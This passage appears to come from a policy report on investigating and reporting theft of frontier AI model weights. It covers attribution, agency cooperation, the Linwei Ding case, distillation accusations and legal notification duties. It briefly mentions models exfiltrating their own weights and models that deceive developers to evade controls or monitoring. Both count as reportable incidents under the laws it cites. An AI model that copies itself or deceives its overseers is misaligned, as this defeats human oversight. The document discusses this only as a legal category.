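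A single clue, such as the timing of commands, can be weak evidence of who carried out an intrusion. Commands that cluster between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC fit office hours in Beijing, but also in Singapore, Taipei and Perth. An AI agent can issue commands at any hour.

Several clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain group was responsible, then find three clues that are each four times as likely if the group did it than if it did not. If the clues are independent, they raise the odds from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88%. If all three come from one rented server that another group could have used, they count as a single clue, and the probability is only about 31%.

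### False trails and shared tools

Intruders sometimes plant false clues. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Part of the file matched malware from a North Korean group, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that this part didn't fit the rest of the program. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

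Other intruders work through another group's hacking operation. In 2019 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers to reach its own targets. A victim that examined only the malware would have attributed the intrusion to Iran.

A claim of responsibility does little to establish who carried out an attack. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) recounts attacks that knocked major American banks' websites offline. An Islamist group claimed them, Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran, and researchers disagreed. American prosecutors charged seven Iranians in 2016, more than three years after the attacks.

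Security firms also give the same intruders different names. In August 2025, CISA and agencies from several countries pooled their investigations of Chinese state-sponsored intrusions and reported that the activity partly overlapped with what companies call Salt Typhoon, Operator Panda and RedMike, among other names (CISA, 2025). The overlap is only partial because each firm defines a group using evidence from its own customers. Two reports may therefore describe the same suspect under different names. When reports do agree, they may both be relying on the same leaked sample.

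### What a stated confidence level means

American intelligence agencies rate how likely a judgement is to be true separately from how good the evidence for it is. Under their common analytic standard, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% or more. Confidence levels describe the quality of the sources and reasoning. High confidence means good information, usually from several sources, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. Low confidence means the information is thin, fragmentary or doubtful.

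Agencies can agree on a judgement but differ in their confidence in it. In January 2017 the CIA, FBI and NSA all judged that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that judgement, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

A developer can use the same terms for its own findings. It might have high confidence that an outsider used an engineer's stolen password, moderate confidence that the outsider belonged to a group that had attacked a chip designer, and low confidence that a government ordered either intrusion. Security companies often use these terms without defining them, so the developer should ask each company for its definitions.

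### Who brings what

| Party | What it brings | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, the inventory of copies, knowledge of what is normal | Sees only its own systems |
| Forensic firm | Malware and server addresses from earlier intrusions | Duties to other clients; no legal powers |
| FBI | Subpoenas, search warrants, power to seize servers | Needs legal grounds; slow when servers are abroad |
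| NSA and allied agencies | Signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages | Often can't reveal it without exposing the source |
| NCSC | Technical help and a link to British intelligence | Doesn't prosecute |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sightings by other AI developers | Voluntary, and the members compete |

If the flow records show that a checkpoint went to a rented server, the developer's staff would probably break American computer crime law by logging in to examine it. But the FBI can get a warrant, copy the server's disk and demand the customer's payment records, which may identify a person when the malware can't.

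Signals intelligence may give the best answer at the strategic level, since an intercepted order shows who was in charge. But an agency that reveals intercepted messages risks losing access to later ones, so it may instead share an address or a file hash without saying where it came from. Investigators can search their own logs for it, and a match is evidence they can show to others. Developers should arrange security clearances for a few staff in advance so that agencies can tell them more.

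The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A developer with staff or servers in the United Kingdom can report an intrusion to it, and the National Crime Agency handles serious criminal cases. The NCSC isn't a regulator, and in 2023 it agreed not to pass a victim's information to the data protection regulator without the victim's consent, which removes one reason to delay reporting.

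The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If the thief tried several developers, another member may have seen the same server or fake job applicant. A developer could begin by sharing addresses and hashes, which give rivals little commercial information, without naming the affected model.

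### Calling the government and preserving other people's records

American agencies' standard instructions for reporting an intrusion are simple. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force, directs victims to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office. The agencies ask for the date, time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected, and a contact person. They also give an NSA address for cybersecurity inquiries.

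Those questions suit an ordinary data breach. For a weight theft, the number of people affected might be zero, so an official reading the form could easily rank it low. The developer should phone an agent it already knows and say in the first sentence that the missing files may be a frontier model. After the arrest of a Google engineer in 2024, Robert Tripp of the FBI said that the Bureau could speed up priority investigations when it already had a relationship with the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

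The first useful request is often to preserve records that others hold. Under American law, the FBI can require a communications or cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, without a court order. The provider doesn't hand over the records until the FBI obtains the proper legal process. A developer can only ask a provider to preserve records, so it should send its own letter within hours and give the FBI the provider's name, the account or address, and the exact times in UTC.

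Records held abroad take longer to obtain. Countries in the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, keep contact points open around the clock for urgent preservation requests. China and Russia aren't members, and a formal request for evidence can take months even between allies.

### Legal protection for shared information

The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. It covers voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as malicious addresses, and "defensive measures". According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies get an antitrust exemption and protection from liability, and they keep privilege and trade secret rights in what they share. The shared material is also exempt from public-records laws.

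According to Perkins Coie's summary, federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes. The statute is somewhat broader. It also lets agencies use the information to investigate espionage and trade secret theft, which a developer whose weights may have been stolen would welcome.

Under the Act, an indicator can include a description of what the thief took but not the weights themselves, and much of a full memory image wouldn't qualify either. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Official guidance also ties liability protection for sharing with the government mainly to channels run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a company that calls the FBI directly may get the Act's other protections but not that one. Lawyers should settle this question before an incident.

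The Act's future is also uncertain. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and on 3 February Congress revived it until 30 September. That extension left its substance unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended the Act to 11 December 2026.

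The House has passed an extension of the cyber information sharing law to 2035 as part of its defence bill, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address free speech, as the main obstacle.

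Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, in which companies and the FBI contained the intruders in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. Wiley advises companies that want the law renewed, and some of that cooperation might have happened anyway. A developer can still call the FBI if the Act lapses, but its lawyers may take longer to agree. To save time, the developer can have them approve in advance a short list of what staff may send whether or not the Act is in force.

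### Legal privilege over the forensic report

Customers and shareholders may sue after a theft and demand the forensic report. Attorney-client privilege and the related protection for material prepared for litigation can keep it confidential, but American courts consider why the company commissioned the report and who received it when deciding whether these protections apply.

Capital One argued that it could withhold the security company Mandiant's report on its 2019 breach. But Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, and the bank had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia treated the report as a business document and ordered the bank to hand it over. In 2021 a court in Washington, D.C., ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce its own breach report, partly because the firm had shared it with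 IT staff and the FBI.

Some companies therefore run two investigations. One team removes the intruder and keeps ordinary technical records, while a second works for outside lawyers and advises on legal risk. This costs more, and both teams need the same few engineers in the first days. Legal privilege covers advice but not facts, so plaintiffs can still seek the logs in a lawsuit. The developer should keep the lawyers' report out of what it sends to the FBI.

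Secrecy can also harm the investigation. If lawyers tell the forensic team not to write down its conclusions, responders may miss a foothold that a colleague has already found.

### Requests to wait

An agency may ask the developer to leave an intruder in place so it can trace the operators. NSA and partner agencies advise organisations hunting state intruders to understand all of the intruders' access before taking any visible step. A developer can agree to leave the intruder in its other systems once it has closed off weight storage.

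If an American agency wants the intruder's connection left open, the developer can normally refuse. The developer will bear most of the loss if this goes wrong, so it should ask for the request in writing, with the responsible official's name, the reason, and an end date. It should also keep the power to cut the connection without asking the agency.

Agencies may also ask a developer not to announce the intrusion, since doing so would warn the thief. Such a request doesn't automatically suspend mandatory reporting, so the developer's lawyers need to check each deadline.

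### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

No agency appears to have publicly attributed the theft of a frontier developer's weights to anyone. The closest official example is from 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun) of using distillation to extract the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, judged the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba the most significant.

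The agencies' September advisory went further than earlier American accusations. In April the White House had spoken mostly of China-based actors using proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory listed which models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly spread their activity across model providers, cloud platforms and access resellers so that no single provider saw all of it.

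This evidence concerns patterns of accounts and queries. Outsiders would need the raw records to check the accusation, and only the American providers could see them. The agencies can compare several providers' reports, which makes their finding stronger than one company's complaint.

The claim about the Chinese state is weaker. According to MeriTalk, the agencies assessed that the activity "likely" occurred with the government's awareness. If they used "likely" in its standard intelligence sense, they meant a probability of 55% to 80%. Even if the government was aware of the activity, it may not have ordered it. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, the agencies expressed much more confidence about the operation than about the strategy behind it.

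The agencies recommended better detection of unusual accounts, wider information sharing among providers, and subtle changes to a model's answers when a provider suspects distillation. Those changes could worsen the answers given to honest customers whose usage looks suspicious.

China rejects such accusations. Its embassy in Washington denied similar claims in the spring and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. Ten days after the advisory, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Neither reply addresses the account-level evidence. It is unclear whether any of the six companies has answered in detail.

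### OpenAI's claim about Moonshot AI

OpenAI has made a narrower accusation, that a campaign beginning on 1 July 2026 tried to copy the hidden reasoning its models produce before answering, at low volume at first and at much higher volume in late July. Asianet Newsable reports that one method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and get the model to decrypt it and write it out in another. OpenAI said that nobody had broken its encryption or reached stored conversations.

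The company couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged to one group. It attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot AI. This attribution leaves open whether those individuals acted for Moonshot and who ran the rest of the campaign. OpenAI shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, where other developers could compare them with their own records.

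The public has less evidence. An account could be linked to a person through payment details, a shared address or a reused email account, and these differ greatly in strength. OpenAI also competes with Moonshot and is preparing to list its shares, so it has a commercial reason to make the accusation. The claim may still be right, but it deserves less weight than a finding that an outside body has checked. Asianet Newsable's report includes no reply from Moonshot.

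### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The clearest insider case involves trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors for confidential files leaving the network, did not detect the uploads. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one.

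| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up offers Ding the post of chief technology officer |
| By May 2023 | Ding founds his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google questions him |
| 8 December | He signs a statement that he has deleted his copies |
| 26 December | He resigns |
| Late December | Google learns that he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, locks his laptop and checks its cameras |
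| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, a day before his booked flight to Beijing |
| 6 March 2024 | The FBI arrests him |

TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* gives most of this chronology, which follows the indictment. Google questioned Ding about 18 months after the first upload. He told its investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. Camera footage later showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so an investigator who relied on door records alone would have placed him in California.

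The signed statement did not stop Ding from taking the files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after promising that they were gone. By questioning him before locking his laptop, Google gave him more than three weeks' warning. In a suspected theft of model weights, a developer should secure the account and devices, and ideally speak to the FBI, before interviewing the suspect.

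Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they increased the charges to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he said he would help China build computing infrastructure that matched international standards.

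On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time of the theft that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The timing matters because Ding applied to the talent programme in late 2023, months after the copying covered by the charges. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the restitution at nearly $190,000.

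Ding's lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and that he wanted to start a company, as many engineers do. They also disputed that the documents were trade secrets. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the material to anyone, according to The Wire China (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

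Without waiting for the appeals, the State Department on 19 October sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms over the theft. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

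Google could identify Ding from its own records, and the FBI found the files within five weeks of the December upload. Prosecutors then spent more than two years trying to connect the theft to the Chinese state and have so far failed to do so in court. The State Department could act on less evidence, because sanctions don't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A developer that hands its evidence to the government should expect agencies to reach different conclusions from it and to publish those conclusions on their own schedules.

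## Whom the law requires a developer to notify, and when

A developer that reports stolen weights to the FBI usually does so by choice. Its legal duties to notify are narrow, especially when someone copies the weights but nobody is hurt and no personal data is taken. Laws in California, New York and Illinois all mention the exfiltration of model weights, but none requires a report until the theft causes death or injury. The most useful duties come from a European code that companies sign voluntarily and from American securities law, which exists to protect shareholders.

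| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Largest penalty | Does a bare theft qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | As above | 5 days | None of its own | Probably, for companies that signed |
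| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Significant incident | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours | 2% of turnover or €10 million, higher in some countries | Probably, if the developer counts as a cloud provider |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data breach | Data protection authority | 72 hours | 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | Only if the weights contain personal data |
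| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency; Attorney General | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
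| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident | Investors, in a public filing | 4 business days after deciding it is material | No fixed cap | Yes, if material |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours | Subpoena and court enforcement | Probably |

No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these rules to a theft of frontier weights, so the last column is based on the rules' wording.

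### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer could argue that copying files harms no property, since the owner still has them, but a regulator could answer that a trade secret loses much of its value once a rival has it.

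The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that offers one way to comply with the Act, sets four deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

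The deadline's wording fits a human thief awkwardly, because it applies if "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, and a model doesn't cause its own theft when somebody copies a file. But the brackets around "self-" would be pointless if the code covered only models that copy themselves, and under its recitals signatories should interpret it according to its purpose. A stronger objection to including human theft is that the glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over the code's. A company could rely on that to justify not reporting a theft that had no further consequences, though it would be taking a considerable risk to avoid filing a confidential report.

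The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, though the company may state that it doesn't yet know some of these details. It must then provide an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that didn't sign can show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so Meta would have to defend its own reading of "serious incident".

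The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, order a recall, and impose fines. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.8 billion for a developer with a turnover of $60 billion. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, so reporting a theft gives the Commission a reason to examine the company's defences. To make companies less worried about reporting, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

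The rules cover unreleased models less clearly, though a thief would probably prefer to steal those. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the code's commitments apply throughout the model's lifecycle.

The fastest duty to notify may come from NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers cloud providers. The Commission's 2024 implementing regulation treats an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, the loss of the provider's trade secrets, and weights kept secret for their commercial value fit that category well. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run cloud services in Europe, although the company that holds the weights may be a different legal entity from the one NIS2 covers. A developer that only sells access to its model over the internet might also count as a cloud provider, and should settle this with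 its national authority before an incident.

### The injury condition in three American states

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury", a condition that the State Assembly's official analysis repeats.

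The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. In New York, they start either then or when the developer determines that one has occurred.

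The injury condition also weakens the emergency rule. All three laws give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that hasn't hurt anyone isn't yet a critical safety incident, even if the thief is dangerous.

New York nearly had a wider rule. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and an amendment followed on 6 January (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Before the amendment, unauthorised access to the weights could be a reportable safety incident (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*), but only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*). Many thefts of a leading model would meet that test. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline and adopted California's definition of a reportable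 incident.

Under the present rule, a state learns of a theft only after the stolen copy has hurt someone and the developer has recognised the connection. Legislators had some reason to make the rule this narrow. A rule covering all unauthorised access would produce reports about employees who opened the wrong folder, and a state office that collected them would become a target for spies.

Summaries of these laws can mislead. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable without mentioning injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as starting the reporting duty in 2028, while Carahsoft, a software distributor, gives the start date as 1 January 2027. The Illinois statute sets no separate start date for incident reports, which supports Carahsoft's date.

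A developer may have to report a model that copies its own weights even if nobody is hurt. All three definitions include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the developer must report a theft to a state can therefore depend on who or what took the weights.

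A developer can also create a notification duty for itself. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework covering how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical incidents (Illinois requires one from 2028). California and New York can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, so a published promise to tell the government about any weight theft would be enforceable. The penalties are small. At the rate assumed earlier, a $1 million penalty would pay for four hours of a 100,000-GPU training run.

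### Listed companies and materiality

Companies listed in the United States have a broader duty. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports, covers any unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality of information on systems the company owns or uses. This includes weights stored in a rented cloud. If the incident is material, the company must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives the period as four days, which would be shorter. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

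Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court told courts in 1988 to weigh both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. A 30% chance of a theft that would reduce a company's value by 5% is an expected loss of 1.5% of that value. No fixed percentage determines materiality, but few boards would want to argue that investors would consider a loss of that size unimportant.

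The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in 2023, it warned that a company may know enough to decide before its investigation is complete, particularly when intruders reach its "crown jewels". For an AI developer, those are the weights. Waiting for flow records to prove that a copy of the weights left the network could count as unreasonable delay.

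Materiality measures harm to investors, which can differ greatly from danger to the public. A foreign intelligence service that keeps a stolen model to itself may never take a customer from the developer. If the model is a year old and the developer has since released a better one, lawyers could reasonably conclude that the theft is immaterial, even if the old model is very good at finding software flaws.

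The US Attorney General can delay the filing by notifying the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, a second can add up to 30, and in extraordinary national security cases a third can add up to 60. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. Justice Department guidelines focus on whether disclosure is dangerous, so showing that the theft was dangerous isn't enough. The company must apply through the FBI as soon as it decides that the incident is material. AT&T received two delays in 2024 after hackers took records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts. It learned of the theft in April and announced it in July.

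In October 2024 the IT company Unisys paid a $4 million SEC penalty for describing its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when it knew that data had been stolen in two intrusions. A prospectus, including Anthropic's, must also be accurate on such matters, so a developer that discovers a material theft before its shares start trading would have to correct its prospectus, even though it doesn't yet file 8-Ks.

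### Federal rules on infrastructure, defence and exports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to creating a general duty to notify the US government, but the rule that would implement it is not in force. The act directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require reports within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of a ransom payment. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

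A large AI developer would probably have to comply with the incident-reporting rule that CISA proposed in 2024 under CIRCIA. The rule would cover most companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, that are too big to count as small businesses. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, and its tests for a reportable incident include a substantial loss of confidentiality. A stolen checkpoint ought to meet that test. Industry has pressed CISA to narrow the proposal, so the coverage and the tests could change.

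CIRCIA would also give CISA more leverage than voluntary reporting does. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) describes a power to subpoena companies that don't report and a proposed requirement to keep records for two years.

A standard Pentagon contract clause requires defence contractors to report, within 72 hours, any incident that affects protected defence information or a system that holds it. The contractor must then preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Theft of a general-purpose model's weights wouldn't normally trigger this duty, but it might if the model was fine-tuned on controlled military documents or its weights were stored on the same servers as such documents.

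Export controls add very little to a developer's duty to notify. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule mainly covered licences for deliberate exports. No replacement that covers weights appears to be in force, and reporting an export violation is normally voluntary.

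The arms export rules are stricter. Anyone who knows that military technical data has gone to an embargoed country such as China must inform the State Department immediately. This duty could apply to the theft of a model trained for weapons work, although lawyers might dispute whether a theft counts as a transfer under the rule.

### When stolen weights count as personal data

Ordinary data-breach laws protect people whose personal information leaks. American state laws typically require notice when someone obtains a name together with a listed item such as a social security number, a driver's license number or bank details. A file of model weights contains none of these, so a developer that had only its weights stolen would usually not have to notify anyone under these laws.

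However, intruders rarely take only one thing. At Fireworks AI, the loss of Uber drivers' personal data led to notices in several states. The bulletin also mentioned incomplete models, but their loss did not require notice by itself. A thief who reaches a research cluster may also find customers' conversations, staff records or raw training text. Investigators should therefore list the personal data on every system the intruder reached, even while they concentrate on the checkpoint.

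The harder question is whether the weights contain personal data. Language models can memorise parts of their training text, and in 2020 researchers got GPT-2 to reproduce a real person's name, address and phone number. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract training data about identifiable people directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use.

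A theft makes that test harder to pass. A developer may argue that its model is anonymous because filters stop it from reciting phone numbers, but the stolen files don't include those filters. The thief can also query the copy without limit and inspect the weights directly. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024, by contrast, that language models store no personal data at all because they hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. The Board's opinion has more authority across the EU, but it calls for a case-by-case assessment.

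If the weights contain personal data, their theft is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The developer must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless harm to people is unlikely. European Data Protection Board guidance treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Unauthorised access is enough, even without proof that data was taken. If the risk to people is high, the developer must tell them too. It can't list everyone whose details a model has memorised, but the GDPR allows a public announcement when individual notices would take disproportionate effort. The theft could therefore become public even when no AI law requires disclosure.

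Before release, a developer can test how much personal data can be extracted from the full weights and keep the results, so that it doesn't have to work out whether to notify within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. A record showing that skilled testers recovered almost nothing would support a decision not to notify. Without such a record, it is safer to file a short report and add to it later, which the GDPR permits.

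### Contracts with hosts, customers and insurers

Contracts often require faster notice than statutes do. Cloud agreements commonly require a customer to report unauthorised use of its account promptly. When a partner runs the model on its own systems, the partner's duty to notify the developer matters more. Most legal deadlines start when the developer becomes aware, so a partner's delay postpones them. Fireworks, for example, took nine days to tell Notion about its second break-in. A contract for hosting weights should require notice within a set number of hours, for suspected access as well as confirmed loss.

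A business customer's contract may require notice of any security incident, or only of incidents that affect the customer's data. Theft of the general model alone might not trigger the narrower clause. Theft of a private version that the customer paid to fine-tune might, because that version may contain traces of the customer's documents and the contract may make it the customer's property. Where the developer processes personal data on a customer's behalf, the GDPR requires it to notify that customer of a breach of that data without undue delay. The customer then has its own 72 hours to notify the supervisory authority.

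Cyber insurance policies usually require notice as soon as practicable, and many insurers pay only for lawyers and forensic firms they approved beforehand. A developer should therefore call its insurer before signing a contract with investigators, if it can do so over a channel the intruder can't read. Policies often exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, so the insurance may cover the investigation but not the loss of the model. Lloyd's of London has also told insurers in its market to exclude some state-backed attacks, mainly those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A theft of weights would rarely do that, but because of the exclusion, a developer still has good reason not to speculate to its insurer that a state was responsible.

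### A worked timetable

Suppose a listed American developer sells its model in the EU and has signed the code of practice. On Monday 1 February 2027 (day 0), when all three state laws are in force, a security engineer sees signs of an intruder. On day 3, a Thursday, investigators find unauthorised reads of the company's best checkpoint. On day 12, a Saturday, they match the reads to a transfer and confirm that a copy left the company's systems.

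| Duty | What starts the clock | Starts | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host and insurer | Suspected misuse of the account; a possible claim | Day 0 | Promptly, so day 0 or 1 |
| Pentagon contract, if protected information is on the system | Discovery of a possible compromise | Day 0, on a cautious reading | Day 3 |
| NIS2, if the developer is a cloud provider | Awareness that trade secrets may have left | Day 3 | Day 4 for a warning, day 6 for a fuller notice |
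| GDPR, if personal data is involved | Awareness of unauthorised access | Day 3 | Day 6, a Sunday |
| CIRCIA, if the rule has taken effect | Reasonable belief in a substantial incident | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| Code of practice | Reasonable suspicion of exfiltration | Day 3 | Day 8 |
| Form 8-K, if the company decides on day 3 | Decision that the incident is material | Day 3 | Day 9 |
| Form 8-K, if it decides on day 12 | As above | Day 12 | Day 18, because of a weekend and Presidents' Day |
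| California, New York and Illinois | Death or injury resulting from the theft | Not started | None |

Day 3 matters more than day 12 because most of the notification periods start with unauthorised reads or a reasonable suspicion, and the reads are good evidence for both. If the company's lawyers count from day 12, they could miss the European deadline by nine days. They also risk a dispute with the SEC over why the company needed more than a week to decide that an intrusion into its most valuable files was important to investors.

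If the company decides on day 3 that the incident is material, it must disclose it in an 8-K by day 9, three days before it knows whether anything left its systems. The company can say in the filing that it hasn't yet determined the impact, but it must amend the filing within four business days of finding out. Because an 8-K is public, the company can't keep watching the intruder in secret after filing one, so if it wants more time it has to ask the FBI about a delay on day 3. If the Attorney General granted the maximum delay, the filing would be due on day 129 (10 June).

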